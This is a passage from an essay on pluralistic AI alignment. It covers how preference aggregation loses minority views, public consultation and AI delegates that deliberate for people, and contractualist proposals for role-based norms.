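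The dataset that Hitzig and colleagues published afterwards shows how a summary can lose minority views. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. The short version keeps at most four, chosen because they were highly rated and compatible with each other. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary, but the short version includes neither request.

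Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. Yet it matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers on 76% of comparisons, and the full version did so on 75%. Because the crowd's ranking is an average, a test against it is unlikely to show what a minority had lost.

OpenAI handles disagreement mainly by letting people override its choices. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which apply to everyone, from defaults, which users and developers can change. The company says models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for very many people. For example, a model should help someone who wants to start a tobacco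 company without first asking them to justify it.

This suits people with unusual tastes, who can tell the model what they want. Non-smokers might have preferred a less helpful model, but they have no say in that conversation. The hard rules are also the part users cannot change. Anyone at the company can propose a revision, but a group of its staff gives final approval.

Companies also have to decide whom to consult. *Who is the public?* (Jessica Dai, 2026) compares users, paid study participants and people who come forward to report a problem. Academic studies typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. At a workshop Dai organised, one speaker showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveys its own users may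 therefore get a much more positive view of AI than it would from the wider public its products affect.

### Delegates that deliberate

Consultations collect people's views but seldom let participants argue with each other. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues gave each person an AI delegate that interviewed them and then joined a discussion on their behalf. Another AI agent drafted the policy and revised it after each round of discussion.

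At first the delegates represented simulated people and wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest permitted round because the delegates already agreed. The researchers then gave the delegates fixed budgets to divide among four priorities, including consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

In 5,947 of these discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person had wanted. Delegates had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later and stating exact figures also helped, though honest figures worked better than exaggerated ones. Delegates that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. Each person had one delegate, but their effective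 weights depended on details like these. Giving everybody one delegate does not make them equal if people who can afford a better model or know how to instruct it get more of what they want.

The researchers next asked 746 Americans to try three methods. On a ten-point scale, participants gave an average of 7.6 to taking part themselves, 6.9 to sending a delegate and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Delegates thus closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part themselves, compared with 68% on a separate satisfaction questionnaire. People rated delegates almost as fair as taking part themselves.

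We can learn little from these results about replacing a public meeting, because even the people who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans. Most thought their delegate had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system. People changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when they sent a delegate.

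That difference matters if the purpose of deliberation is to let people change their minds. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict such changes. It compared simulated panels with a South Korean citizens' panel that debated in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among members of the real panel who took a side, support for finishing them rose from 57% to 59% by the end. The simulated panels, based on real survey respondents, started anywhere from 29% to 89% in favour, and after three rounds of debate all of them had a majority against. Delegates who interview the people they represent have better information than these agents had, but they still have to guess how those people would respond to arguments the people themselves never hear.

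### Agreeing on norms instead of adding up preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue against treating aggregate preferences as the goal. They think preferences are evidence of people's values and reasons, and that some values cannot be placed on a common scale, even within one person's life. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects could negotiate and accept. A driverless car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would help its user but refuse to harm others directly. When two options are hard to compare, it would help the user choose without claiming to know which is best.

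One of their examples illustrates the change. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment would favour allowing it, but the same people might agree that copyright holders deserve a veto. The survey question measured what users would enjoy, not what they think a chatbot ought to do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons. Optimising everyone's preferences at once would require enormous amounts of information and computation, and no company or government has an incentive to build a perfectly impartial planner. People who disagree about what matters in life can often still agree on a rule. If they can't, each group could use its own AI, as long as the systems do little harm to outsiders. When negotiation would be too slow, an AI could follow the norms people would have agreed to.

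The proposal works well for many everyday systems, but the norms still favour some people over others. Marc Schreiber, the San Francisco pedestrian, preferred Waymo's cars when they kept strictly to the traffic laws. A norm that requires this slows Jennifer Jeffries down. Nobody has multiplied her utility by a weight, and she might accept the norm as fair, but it still puts his preference ahead of her convenience. The traffic laws also don't specify how long a car should wait after a pedestrian has crossed, so the developer has to choose.

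Weights can return more directly when someone decides whose agreement counts. Bachmann and colleagues, who also want the public to have more control over AI, say that different groups may need different weights at each stage of a system's development. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want agreements that leave everyone better off than a fair starting position would, or that nobody could reasonably reject. Both tests require someone to judge first which starting position is fair or which objections are reasonable, and a person whose objections are never judged reasonable has, in effect, a weight of zero.

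Predicting what people would agree to raises the aggregation problem again, because an AI needs some standard for choosing one hypothetical agreement over another. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which develops a similar approach, assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit and defines that benefit in terms of people's preferences or welfare, perhaps aggregated in an unusual way. A designer could instead compare the strongest individual complaints against each norm, which would stop many small benefits from outweighing one grave harm. This avoids adding up benefits across people, but someone still has to judge whose complaint is stronger.

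Negotiation can also produce bad norms. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that an agreement among people with harmful values may legitimize those values, and calls for a minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away. In 1800, slaveholders and other free citizens could have agreed on norms for an AI that helped run plantations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could rightly object that enslaved people were affected and had not agreed, but this objection relies on giving enslaved people standing before the negotiation starts. Chickens and people not yet born could not negotiate even with standing, so somebody would have to speak for them.

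Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer that nobody build a single AI to decide how humanity's resources are used. Many systems with limited roles would leave more decisions to the people concerned and make mistakes easier to correct. But the conflict over the land would remain, because a farming company and a conservation group could still want the same valley even if each one's AI followed the norms of its role perfectly.
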